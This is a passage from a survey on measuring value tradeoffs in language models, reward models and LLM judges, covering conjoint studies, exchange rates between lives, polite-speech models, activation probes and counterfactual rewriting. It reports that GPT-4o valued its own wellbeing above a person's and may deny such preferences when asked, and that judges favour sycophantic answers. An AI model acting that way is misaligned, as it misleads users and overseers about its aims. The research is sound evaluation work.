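Reusens and colleagues use the human values as a reference point for the models' values, not as correct answers. There is no correct choice between a view and a club, and the human values come from guests at one hotel more than ten years ago. Adjusting for inflation raises the club's value from 437 to 515 but barely changes the comparison.

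### How the prompt changes the prices

The prompt described the club at more length than the other features, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the team cut this description to say only that the user has access, Llama's figure for the club fell from 1,874 to 864, and the other two models' figures fell by almost half. The team then added celebrities' boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbour view. Gemini's figure for the view nearly doubled, and the other two models' figures rose to more than four times their earlier averages.

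Some of this could be a reasonable response to information, since a club known to serve breakfast is worth more than one that might not. The boats are harder to justify this way. Either way, the experiment measures the value of a feature as described, so a hotel could raise a feature's apparent value by writing more about it.

The order of the rooms mattered too. Llama favoured whichever room came first, and dividing the strength of this preference by its weight on price shows that a room listed second had to be about HK$960 cheaper to compete equally. For Gemini, the same calculation gives about HK$100. When the team swapped the order of every pair, the figures for the club changed by less than 20%, but Llama's figure for the view fell from 511 to 193 and GPT-4o's rose from 116 to 365. The models still valued the club more than the guests did and the view less, so the direction of these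 differences is more reliable than their size.

Describing the user had the largest effect. One persona was a business traveller whose company pays for everything and wants the stay to be as comfortable as possible. With this persona, the club's value rose to HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini, compared with HK$513 for the business travellers in the 2015 study. Gemini's figure is nearly 29 times the price of the most expensive room.

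The persona probably makes price almost irrelevant, which is a sensible reading of the instruction. Each value is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, so a smaller weight raises them all. Gemini's six values rose by factors of 26 to 131. The ratios between features changed less. Gemini valued the club at 5.1 times the minibar upgrade before the persona and 4.9 times after it. The club's value relative to a refundable booking rose more, from 1.9 to 8.0 times, but no ratio changed a hundredfold.

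Past choices had a similar effect. Showing the model three earlier decisions in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the club's value by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10.1 for Gemini. Three cheap choices generally lowered the values. A single example had a less consistent effect. One cheap choice lowered Llama's and Gemini's values but raised GPT-4o's for everything except the minibar. With both the business persona and three expensive choices, Gemini's weight on price became positive, meaning that a higher price made it more likely to choose a room, so dividing by that weight no longer gave a meaningful value.

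The estimates also failed when models almost always chose the cheaper room. When the user was a student travelling on a tight budget, Gemini chose it in all 240 dilemmas, which left no tradeoff to estimate. Llama and GPT-4o chose it in more than 95% of them, and several of their estimated values were negative, including Llama's −HK$190 for the club.

Reusens and colleagues could not get usable estimates from the smaller models they tried (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a version of Anthropic's Haiku), even without a persona. The logit explained little of these models' choices, and the estimated weight on price was sometimes positive. The models often picked the first room whatever it offered, and Llama 3.2 3B always did. Choices that depend only on position can't show whether or how a model weighs features such as the club and the harbour.

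Among the three larger models, Gemini's values were the most stable when the team reworded the descriptions. Llama's were the least stable, and some turned negative. Quoting the prices in US dollars made less difference than the team expected.

### Exchange rates between lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to much more important goods in *Utility Engineering*. They gave a model two short descriptions of the world and asked which it would prefer, letting it answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each option.

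They then fitted Thurstone's model of noisy choice, which gives each outcome $o$ a mean utility $\mu_o$ and a variance $\sigma_o^2$. The predicted chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ standing for the cumulative normal distribution. To get exchange rates, they used outcomes of the form "N units of X", such as a number of people from one country saved from terminal illness, and fitted a curve to the utilities of each good:

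$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Two quantities are equivalent when their curves give the same utility. If two goods have the same coefficient $a$, then $N$ units of $X$ match $M$ units of $Y$ when

$$\frac{N}{M} = e^{(b_Y - b_X)/a}$$

The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied a rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. A second experiment compared years of healthy life for particular individuals, and GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

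In the formula, the rate depends on both $a$ and the gap between $b_Y$ and $b_X$. A rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3 when $a = 1$, but only 0.58 when $a = 0.25$. A large rate can therefore mean that nationality strongly affects the choices, or that the number of lives hardly affects them. Gemini's price for the club under the business persona was ambiguous in the same way.

Critics have focused on what the question means. Each option reports a piece of news, for example that some people from one country have survived an illness, but doesn't say what happens to the people in the other option. One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with options that stated both who is saved and who dies, and the preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker.

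The researchers replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities needn't be the same. They had also tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", which changed the results little. But they reported that letting the model reason before answering brought the rates much closer to one.

Another complaint was that the order of the options sometimes affected an answer more than their content did. The researchers replied that a model with no preference still has to pick something and may always pick "A", so averaging over both orders correctly records indifference. The choices weren't random, since Mazeika and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random.

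That shows GPT-4o's answers to this question were orderly, but not that the ten-to-one rate holds for the model in general. Spelling out the consequences and allowing time to reason both shrank the differences, and a careful person would want both before making such a choice. No one tested whether GPT-4o would apply the rate when allocating medical aid or advising a government.

### Telling someone that their cake is bad

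The conflict between honesty and kindness is closer to what a judge of text has to weigh. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues built in 2020 to explain how people soften criticism. In a typical story, someone has baked a cake and asks a knowledgeable friend how it tasted. The language model is told the friend's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks what the friend would say from eight phrases, which are four descriptions and their negations. One of them is "not amazing", which people often choose when they want to be both kind and informative about a terrible cake.

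The polite-speech model assumes that a speaker values a phrase $u$ as a weighted sum of three goals:

$$U(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}} U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}} U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}} U_{\text{pre}}$$

The informational part $U_{\text{inf}}$ is the logarithm of the probability that the listener works out the true rating. The social part $U_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of stars the listener thinks the cake got. The presentational part $U_{\text{pre}}$ measures how well the phrase makes the speaker seem to have a chosen balance $\phi$ of honesty and kindness, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative). With the presentational part held fixed, the tradeoff slope $\omega_{\text{inf}}/\omega_{\text{soc}}$ is the number of extra stars in the listener's estimate that make up for losing one unit of information.

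Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning or a moderate amount. A little reasoning raised $\phi$ by 0.23 on average, which means the models put more weight on appearing informative. A moderate amount raised it by 0.21, so reasoning longer made no further difference. The weight on actually being informative also rose for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Google's models showed no significant change in any of the three weights.

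Instructions moved the weights in the expected directions, but further than they move people's. Yoon and colleagues found a $\phi$ of 0.49 in people asked to be informative and 0.37 in people asked to be kind. Language models told to be informative had a $\phi$ well above 0.49, and their $\phi$ dropped sharply when they were told to make someone feel good. Models given the second instruction also put less weight on information and more on how they came across, which Murthy and colleagues suggest is a signature of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

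The comparison with people is rough because the two studies used different rating scales. The original study used zero to three hearts to rate cakes, and the new one used one to five stars because language models see more star ratings in training. The social and informational parts both depend on the scale, so equal weights in the two studies wouldn't mean equal slopes.

The team also followed two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, through further training. They trained each model with every combination of two preference datasets and two algorithms, for eight runs in total. The weights the models gave to goals such as information and kindness changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information, and data that emphasised helpfulness and harmlessness to a higher weight on kindness.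 The starting model seemed to matter more than either the data or the algorithm, and the gap between Qwen and Llama remained at the end.

### Reading priorities from a model's activations

All the experiments so far infer a tradeoff from what a model chooses. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They wrote requests that set two values against each other, such as honesty and helpfulness in a request for a glowing review of a café the user has never visited. They ran each request with an instruction to put one value first, and again with the priority reversed. Another language model, Kimi K2.6, then scored from 0 to 100 how well the response preserved each value. Che and Wu tried to predict the difference between the two scores from the activations.

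The study covers ten values and 16 pairs of them. Che and Wu could have trained a separate predictor for each pair, but they wanted to know whether the conflicts share a common structure. In the simplest version of their method, each value $i$ has a single number $\lambda_i$, called its loading, and the activations for a given response reduce to a single number $z$. The predicted margin between values $i$ and $j$ is

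$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\, z$$

If honesty and privacy each appear in other pairs, their loadings are known, so the formula can predict the outcome of a conflict between them without labelled examples of that conflict.

Che and Wu tested this on five models, leaving out one pair of values at a time. They scored the predictions by how often a response that favoured one value ranked above a response that favoured the other, where 0.5 is chance. Average scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Predictions were better for conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than for those between two protective values, such as fairness and privacy. When Che and Wu also used examples from the target pair, they could predict the outcome before the model began its response, with scores of 0.79 to 0.88. A classifier that saw only the text of the prompt scored 0.68 to 0.70.

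They also pushed Qwen2.5-7B's activations one way and then the other along the predicted direction, which moved the judged margin by an average of 42.8 points over eight pairs. A direction fitted to the pair itself moved it by 59.0 points, and a random direction by 3.2. So the direction affects what the model writes, at least in this model and at the one layer they tested.

These results don't give a slope, because the method predicts which value will win in a given response, and Che and Wu say it measures ranking and direction, not calibrated sizes. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loadings for honesty and privacy differed by only 0.007, but the predictions for that pair scored 0.93, so a small gap between loadings doesn't mean that a model is nearly indifferent between two values. The outcomes also come from an LLM judge, Kimi, so any fault in how it scores honesty or privacy would carry over into the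 results.

### Standing in for survey respondents

If language models could reproduce people's tradeoffs, an auditor might use them in place of an expensive human panel. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this on six published conjoint studies, divided into 13 set-ups. They gave five models the demographic details of each original respondent and, where the records allowed, the same pairs to choose between. One of the six studies was the immigration experiment that Goplerud and colleagues reanalysed.

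| What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each attribute level appears among the chosen options | Close to people's in all 13 set-ups, with all five models |
| Which full combinations of attributes win | Significantly different from people's in 121 of 165 runs |
| Each simulated respondent's choices against the real person's | Below the team's threshold in every case tested |
| Direction of the attribute effects | Usually near or above 70% agreement |
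| Size of the attribute effects | Rarely inside people's 95% intervals for as many as 70% of the effects |

A model can thus easily match people's overall choices without matching the effects of the attributes. Suppose an attribute has two equally common levels, and one level raises an option's chance of being chosen by 5 percentage points among people and 15 among simulated respondents. That level appears in 52.5% of the options people choose and 57.5% of those the model chooses. These shares look similar, although one effect is three times the other. A model that chose at random would have a share of 50%, which is even closer to people's.

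A difference in the size of effects doesn't prove that the slopes differ, because a model with the same slopes as people will still show larger effects throughout if it chooses more consistently. This might explain the results of a study of global climate agreements, where the models' effects correlated strongly with people's but differed greatly in size. It can't explain all the results, because in other studies, including one on candidates' gender, the correlation was often weak. Hung and colleagues compared the effects one by one, so their results don't show how often the ratios between effects would have matched.

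For many attributes, the estimates also varied more from one model to another than sampling error would explain, whereas changing the temperature (the randomness in a model's answers) made little difference. The models had probably seen the published findings during training, so even the successes may overstate how well they do, and Hung and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. An auditor who needs to know how much warmth doctors would accept in exchange for a loss of correctness can't yet replace them with simulated doctors.

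### From choosing to judging

Murthy and colleagues describe a third-person version of their cake stories as simulating an LLM judge. But even in that version, the model predicts what a speaker would be most likely to say, and it could correctly predict a white lie while giving it a low grade for honesty.

Changing the form of a question can change the answer even when the topic stays the same. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' forced choices, then compared them with the models' open-ended answers to questions such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility a little over 60% of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many paintings, but the forced choices still didn't predict a large share of the answers. Asking a model to grade options instead of choosing between them is arguably a bigger change.

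Mazeika and colleagues warn against confusing a reward model's scores with a language model's own values. Some traits may still carry over, since developers often build reward models from existing language models. Murthy and colleagues cite work that traced biases in reward models to the language models they were built from. An unusual slope in a language model is therefore a reason to check a reward model built from it, but it doesn't replace that check.

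The hotel experiment applies more directly to LLM judges, because they also work from prompts. Two sentences about the user changed Gemini's slope between the club and a refundable booking from 1.9 to 8.0. A judge's slope therefore depends on both the model and its rubric, and an auditor has to measure it with the rubric in place. None of these studies compared a model's slopes when choosing between and judging the same answers, so they don't show how much carries over from one task to the other. Researchers could test this with a set of answers that vary in correctness and warmth, estimating the slope once when the model picks an answer to send to a user and once when it grades the same answers.

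## How can one quality of a text be changed while the rest stays fixed?

To estimate a slope, an auditor needs answers that differ only in correctness or only in warmth. Such answers rarely occur naturally, because a warmer answer is often longer or vaguer too. The auditor can instead ask a language model to rewrite an answer, but the model tends to change more than it was asked to.

### Why differences between texts mislead

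Comparing the average scores of existing warm and cold answers can mislead us about how much a judge rewards warmth, because the two groups may also differ in correctness. Suppose the warm answers in a pool are on average one unit warmer than the cold ones but 0.6 units less correct. The judge from the medical example scores answers as $c + w$, and the doctors score them as $3c + w$, so both add one point per unit of warmth. But the judge gives the warm answers 0.4 points more on average, while the doctors give them 0.8 points less and so seem to dislike warmth.

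A regression on correctness and warmth would fix this example, but only because someone has measured correctness. It can't adjust for typos or formatting that nobody recorded. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, avoid the problem by defining an attribute's effect as the difference between two versions of the same response:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, Y(1)) - r(x, Y(0))\right]$$

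Here $x$ is the prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response with the attribute, and $Y(0)$ is the same response without it. Statisticians call this quantity the average treatment effect (ATE), with the attribute as the treatment. A dataset contains only one of the two versions, so the auditor has to produce the other as a counterfactual rewrite, which is meant to change only the attribute.

The auditor can also average over only the responses that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it. The two averages may differ, since making a warm answer cold might lower a judge's score more than making a cold answer warm raises it.

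### Rewriting twice

RATE uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite responses, with instructions to change one attribute, such as making the response longer, and nothing else. GPT-4o usually makes the requested change, but it also corrects typos almost every time. An auditor who compares the original's score with the rewrite's would therefore count any points gained from the corrected typos as an effect of the attribute.

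Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite. If the original answer is warm, GPT-4o first writes a cold version and then makes that version warm again. The auditor sets the original aside and compares the two rewrites. Neither has typos, so the typos no longer affect the difference. Writing $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that gives the attribute the value $w$, the estimate for one response is

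$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - r(\text{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ r(\text{Re}(y,1)) - r(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

and the average of $\delta$ over all responses estimates the ATE. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

The proof that this works relies on two assumptions. The first is that the incidental changes, $\xi$, come from the same distribution whichever way the rewriter is changing the attribute. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts, $r = r_W + r_\xi$, where $r_W$ depends on the attribute and on features the rewriter never alters, and $r_\xi$ depends on the incidental changes. Calling the changes in the two rewrites $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$, the expected difference between their rewards is

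$$r_W(1) - r_W(0) + \mathbb{E}[r_\xi(\xi_1)] - \mathbb{E}[r_\xi(\xi_2)]$$

The last two terms are equal under the first assumption, so they cancel and leave the effect of the attribute.

### When the errors don't cancel

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds something in one direction and removes it in the other. Suppose GPT-4o makes answers warmer by adding 30 words of sympathy and colder by cutting 30 words. If a reward model gives 0.01 points per word, the estimate for warmth includes 0.3 points for length, and rewriting twice doesn't remove them. The auditor can check for this by comparing the lengths of the warm and cold rewrites.

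In a more serious case from Reber and colleagues' sample rewrites, GPT-4o was asked to make a description of a university degree negative. It changed "able to" to "unable to", and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Changing it back raised the reward to 0.109. The double rewrite method attributes the whole 0.070 difference to sentiment, but the edit also reversed what the answer claimed. An auditor comparing warmth with correctness needs edits to tone that leave the facts unchanged.

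The assumption also fails if each pass through the rewriter polishes the text further. If a pass in either direction adds $p$ points, $\delta$ is too high by $p$ for responses that started with the attribute and too low by $p$ for the others. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are the same size, but not in each group's average.

The second assumption fails when the attribute interacts with an incidental change. Suppose a judge adds 1 point for warmth when the text is clean but only 0.4 when it is full of typos. The rewriter removes the typos, so RATE reports an effect of 1 even if most of the original answers contain typos. *JudgeProfile* warns that LLM judges may rely on interactions between attributes. Reber and colleagues present the two assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that the method can work but not that it will in a given case.

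The attribute doesn't clearly apply to some texts. When GPT-4o had to express sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, it wrote a question about whether they should be "frustratingly square".

### Typos, vowels and length

To test the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew, so they chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. They then added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also correcting the typos, and it scored −5.6. Rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

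The same happened across the dataset. As the share of misspelt words rose, the simple comparison and the single rewrite both showed an increasingly negative effect of starting with a vowel, while the estimate from the double rewrite stayed near zero.

In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and gradually increased the share of positive reviews among the long ones. As that share rose, the simple comparison gave larger estimates of length's effect. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only the double rewrite's stayed constant. These tests favour RATE because GPT-4o corrects typos in both directions, as the first assumption requires. They don't show how RATE performs when the incidental changes depend on the direction of the rewrite.

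Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known bias towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. The company NCSOFT built one of the reward models to try to correct such biases in an earlier model. By RATE's estimates, the newer model improved less on length than the simple comparison suggests, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

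Other evidence does support some length bias. Lamparth and colleagues list nine studies, from 2020 to 2026, that found reward models respond to length independently of content quality. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of answers to school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. An older reward model favoured the long versions, but newer ones could overcorrect and penalise them, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on the model. The size of the effect also depends on what the extra words contain, because a naturally longer answer often includes more information, while GPT-4o had instructions to add only length.

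### How much would any rewording do?

A judge may react to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 14.9% rate alone doesn't establish gender bias.

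One proposal is to compare every targeted edit with a harmless paraphrase of about the same size, because larger paraphrases change more answers. In a test that asked whether a patient could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when 5% of the tokens were altered and 14% when 60% were. A paraphrase much larger than the edit would therefore make the edit's effect look too small, and a much smaller one would make it look too large.

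Yang and colleagues used this baseline to re-examine a study that had found language models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three medical decisions, five measures of change and two models. The edit had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing in only five tests, all of which added colourful language and used the smaller model. Checking only against the model's own randomness would not have been enough, because the effect of the edit exceeded the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 it didn't exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

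Some effects are still detectable against the paraphrasing baseline. When the subject of a professional biography was changed from a man to a woman, Qwen3-32B's log odds of calling the person a professor instead of a nurse fell by about 0.5. Gender swaps in both directions, taken together, changed the verdict only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because the model usually favored one occupation strongly.

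A null result means only that an effect can't be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing. The re-examined study had just 100 patient descriptions. Paraphrasing can also change a text's meaning, which makes the test stricter.

RATE's double rewrite removes changes that push the score in a consistent direction, such as corrected typos. The paraphrase baseline shows how far scores move when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, so the auditor can judge whether a difference on a particular answer is worth interpreting. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes similar checks for LLM judges, testing whether their scores stay stable when a response is paraphrased or its layout or length changes.

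### Edits that flip a verdict

Another approach starts from a verdict and looks for edits that would reverse it. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) does this for 15 attributes, including correctness, clarity, harmlessness and verbosity. Given a pair of responses, GPT-4o picks out the words in each that bear on one attribute, then uses them to guide a rewrite that makes the winner worse or the loser better. If the reward model's preference flips, the attribute was strongly relevant to the verdict; if not, it was less relevant. The share of pairs that flip gives a rough measure of the reward model's sensitivity to each attribute.

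Changing one quality at a time can reveal differences between reward models that prefer the same response. In one example, two models both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to identify the number's owner. Making the preferred response less assertive or less relevant was enough to flip the first model's preference. Of the five edits that most lowered the second model's score for that response, only those targeting sensitivity and informativeness flipped its preference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference had a more trustworthy basis.

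On two datasets of short responses, the search found flips for both the winner and the loser in 69% and 80% of pairs, but on a dataset of much longer responses it found them in only 33%. Undirected rewriting found them in at most 26% of pairs.

A flip rate also depends on how far apart the two scores were before the edit, so it doesn't measure the size of the edit's effect. The medical judge scores answer B 0.5 points above answer A, so any edit that lowers B's score by more than 0.5 flips the verdict. If B were ahead by 2 points, an edit would have to lower its score by more than 2, even though the judge's weights would be the same. Edits that only just flip the verdict are the most informative for an auditor, because the judge then scores the two answers almost equally.

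*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a reward model's preferences by adding the quality an explanation names to one response and removing it from another. If the explanation is that the model favors concrete examples, adding some to the losing response should raise its score, and removing them from the winning response should lower its score. Explanations produced by Jiang and colleagues' method passed both tests 19% to 23% of the time across three reward models. He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on the results of such tests, and its explanations passed both 38% to 48% of the time. Requiring both tests guards against a rewriter that simply polishes the text, since polishing would make the first test easier to pass but the second harder. The tests check only whether the score moves in the predicted direction, not how far it moves.

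### Training on edited answers

Developers can also use edited answers to change a reward model. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, first ask a language model which attributes determine the quality of an answer, such as factual accuracy or relevance. They then produce versions that are better or worse on one of these attributes, and train the reward model to prefer the better version. To stop it from rewarding anything else, they also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Neither answer is any use for that question, so the reward model should ignore the differences between them. For a pair with score difference $\Delta$, the tie adds the penalty

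$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The penalty is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, the method raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% for a model that compares pairs directly.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits only to diagnose the training data. Fixed rules strip surface features such as formatting and stock phrases from the chosen response. If this changes the score difference a lot or flips the preference, the training pair gets less weight, because the reward model seems to rely on those features. *DynaCF* recalculates the weights throughout training as the model changes. For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more elaborate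 style, from 41.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on easy pairs barely changed. Weights calculated only once, before training, lowered accuracy on hard pairs to 38.5%.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's rewrites to compare preference models with people. They then fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the version with an exaggerated feature, such as extra jargon, was labelled worse. Disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench performance changed little.

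All three methods treat an attribute as either a mark of quality or a distraction. Warmth in a medical answer is a real good that matters less than correctness, but training pairs that only rank warmer answers above less warm ones, and more correct answers above less correct ones, don't show how much less. The tie penalty could in principle teach how much warmth makes up for a loss of correctness. A developer would label two answers a tie when one is a unit less correct and three units warmer than the other, but would first need to know how large a unit of each is.

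### From effects to slopes

These methods measure effects, flips or directions, and none of them gives a tradeoff slope. It may seem that an auditor could get one by dividing the effect of a correctness edit by the effect of a warmth edit. But suppose the edits change correctness by $\Delta c$ and warmth by $\Delta w$. For a score that is a weighted sum,

$$\frac{\text{effect of the correctness edit}}{\text{effect of the warmth edit}} = \frac{\partial S/\partial c}{\partial S/\partial w} \cdot \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta w} = \text{slope} \cdot \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta w}$$

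The ratio equals the slope only if the two edits are the same size. The table shows what happens in the medical example when the correctness edit is always one unit but the warmth edit varies.

| Size of the warmth edit | Judge's ratio (true slope 1) | Doctors' ratio (true slope 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 2 | 6 |
| 1 unit | 1 | 3 |
| 2 units | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A rewriter that adds a single kind phrase and one that adds a paragraph of sympathy would therefore give very different slopes for the same judge. An instruction such as "make this warmer" doesn't specify how large the edit should be. In another of RATE's samples, the original calls bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup, although the dataset labels the text as negative. Rewriting it to be positive raised the reward by only 0.002. Rewriting that version to be negative turned the soup into a "disappointing" example and lowered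 the reward by 0.052. Both edits flipped the label, but the second changed the sentiment far more. RATE divides its effects by the spread of the scores, which corrects for the scale of the reward but not for the size of the edit.

In every row of the table, the doctors' ratio is three times the judge's. Both scored the same edits, so $\Delta c/\Delta w$ cancels when the auditor divides one ratio by the other. The auditor can therefore tell that the judge overvalues warmth by a factor of three without knowing the size of any edit. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) makes a similar comparison outside text evaluation, estimating the exchange rates of people and language models from how they assign the same tasks.

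The shortcut works only if both scores are close to linear over the range of the edits. Suppose the judge scores answers as $c + 1.2w - 0.2w^2$, so that each extra unit of warmth adds less than the one before. Starting from $w = 0$, a warmth edit of one unit gives ratios of 1 for the judge and 3 for the doctors, which again differ by a factor of three. An edit of three units gives ratios of 0.56 and 1, which differ by a factor of only 1.8.

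### Graded edits and the indifference point

Some attributes have natural units. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), which tests judges of speech, makes recordings 3 or 6 decibels louder or quieter. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) removes 30% or 50% of the evidence shown to a judge. For correctness, an auditor could count errors or use a checklist, as *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) does. Each better answer then meets all the requirements met by the one below it and at least one more.

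Warmth has no such unit, but comparisons can supply one. In *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose which of two sentences was angrier, happier or more formal. They turned its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. A 100-point gap predicts that the higher-rated sentence will win 64% of comparisons. On the anger scale, "I respect your opinion" is near 1,289 points and "I've had enough of this nonsense!" is near 1,994. People's choices between sentences from the same collection closely matched the predicted percentages.

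The auditor could rate a few hundred answers for warmth and then place each new rewrite by comparing it with answers of similar warmth. Zhou and colleagues found that this could cut the number of comparisons to a third. An Elo gap depends on how reliably raters notice a difference, and less consistent raters would produce smaller gaps for the same texts, so the auditor should use one set of ratings for both the judge and the reference.

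With a scale in place, the auditor can write each answer at several levels of warmth and compare the scores. When correctness is zero, the curved judge above gives 0, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8 points to answers with warmth 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each added unit of warmth raises the score by less. A curve fitted to these scores gives a rate of 0.83 units of warmth per point for a cold answer ($w = 0$) and 2.5 for a warm one ($w = 2$). A single edit from 0 to 3 would have given 1.67, which is correct only at $w = 1.5$.

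Searching for the indifference point avoids the division. Suppose the auditor takes the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen and writes a version that is vague about the bleeding risk, making it half a unit less correct. The auditor then gradually makes the vague version warmer to find the point where the judge, and separately the doctors, are equally likely to choose either version. The judge reaches that point at 0.5 units of added warmth and the doctors at 1.5. Dividing by the half unit of correctness gives their slopes of 1 and 3. Even without a scale for correctness, the auditor can say that the doctors need three times as much added warmth as the judge to accept the same omission. Both versions should go through the rewriter the same number of times, so that polishing doesn't favour one of them.

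With a reward model, the auditor only has to find where the two scores are equal. An LLM judge or a doctor may choose inconsistently, so the auditor has to estimate where the choices reach 50%. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) does this for money by fitting a logistic curve to language models' decisions about how much payment makes up for an inconvenience such as a longer wait. Perception researchers often use a quicker method called a staircase, which *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026) describes. Here the auditor would lower the vague answer's warmth one step whenever the judge picks it and raise it one step whenever the judge picks the accurate answer. The warmth then moves back and forth around the 50% point, so few comparisons have an obvious winner.

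There may be no indifference point. In *Cash or Comfort?*, the language model Mixtral tended to accept any payment for waiting an extra hour for a food delivery and to refuse any payment for a painful stimulus at half the user's tolerance. Similarly, the doctors might reject the vague answer however warm it is. If the warmest usable rewrite adds two units of warmth and the doctors still choose the accurate answer, the auditor knows only that they want more than two units of warmth for that half unit of correctness, so the doctors' slope over that range is above 4.

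## How do reward models and LLM judges weigh the qualities of a response?

The best evidence about what a judge rewards comes from editing one quality of an answer and seeing whether the verdict changes. Most studies use easier methods, either fitting weights to a judge's verdicts on existing answers or reading the reasons the judge gives. Studies using each of the three methods have found judges that seem to weigh qualities differently from people, from one another or from their own explanations. But no study appears to have used controlled edits to measure how strongly a judge responds to a change in a quality and compared that with how strongly people respond.

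### Editing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features that language models tend to overuse: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each of 100 questions per feature, they used RATE's double rewrite to make two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that feature. They collected three human judgements per pair and took the majority as the human preference. Four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the same kinds of pairs.

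The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, so a high rate isn't necessarily a fault. But the reward models chose the jargon-filled and vague versions far more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority on more than half of those pairs.

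LLM judges chose the sycophantic version of a response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Reward models chose it about as often as people did but disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of individual pairs, so similar overall rates can hide a lot of disagreement about which response is better.

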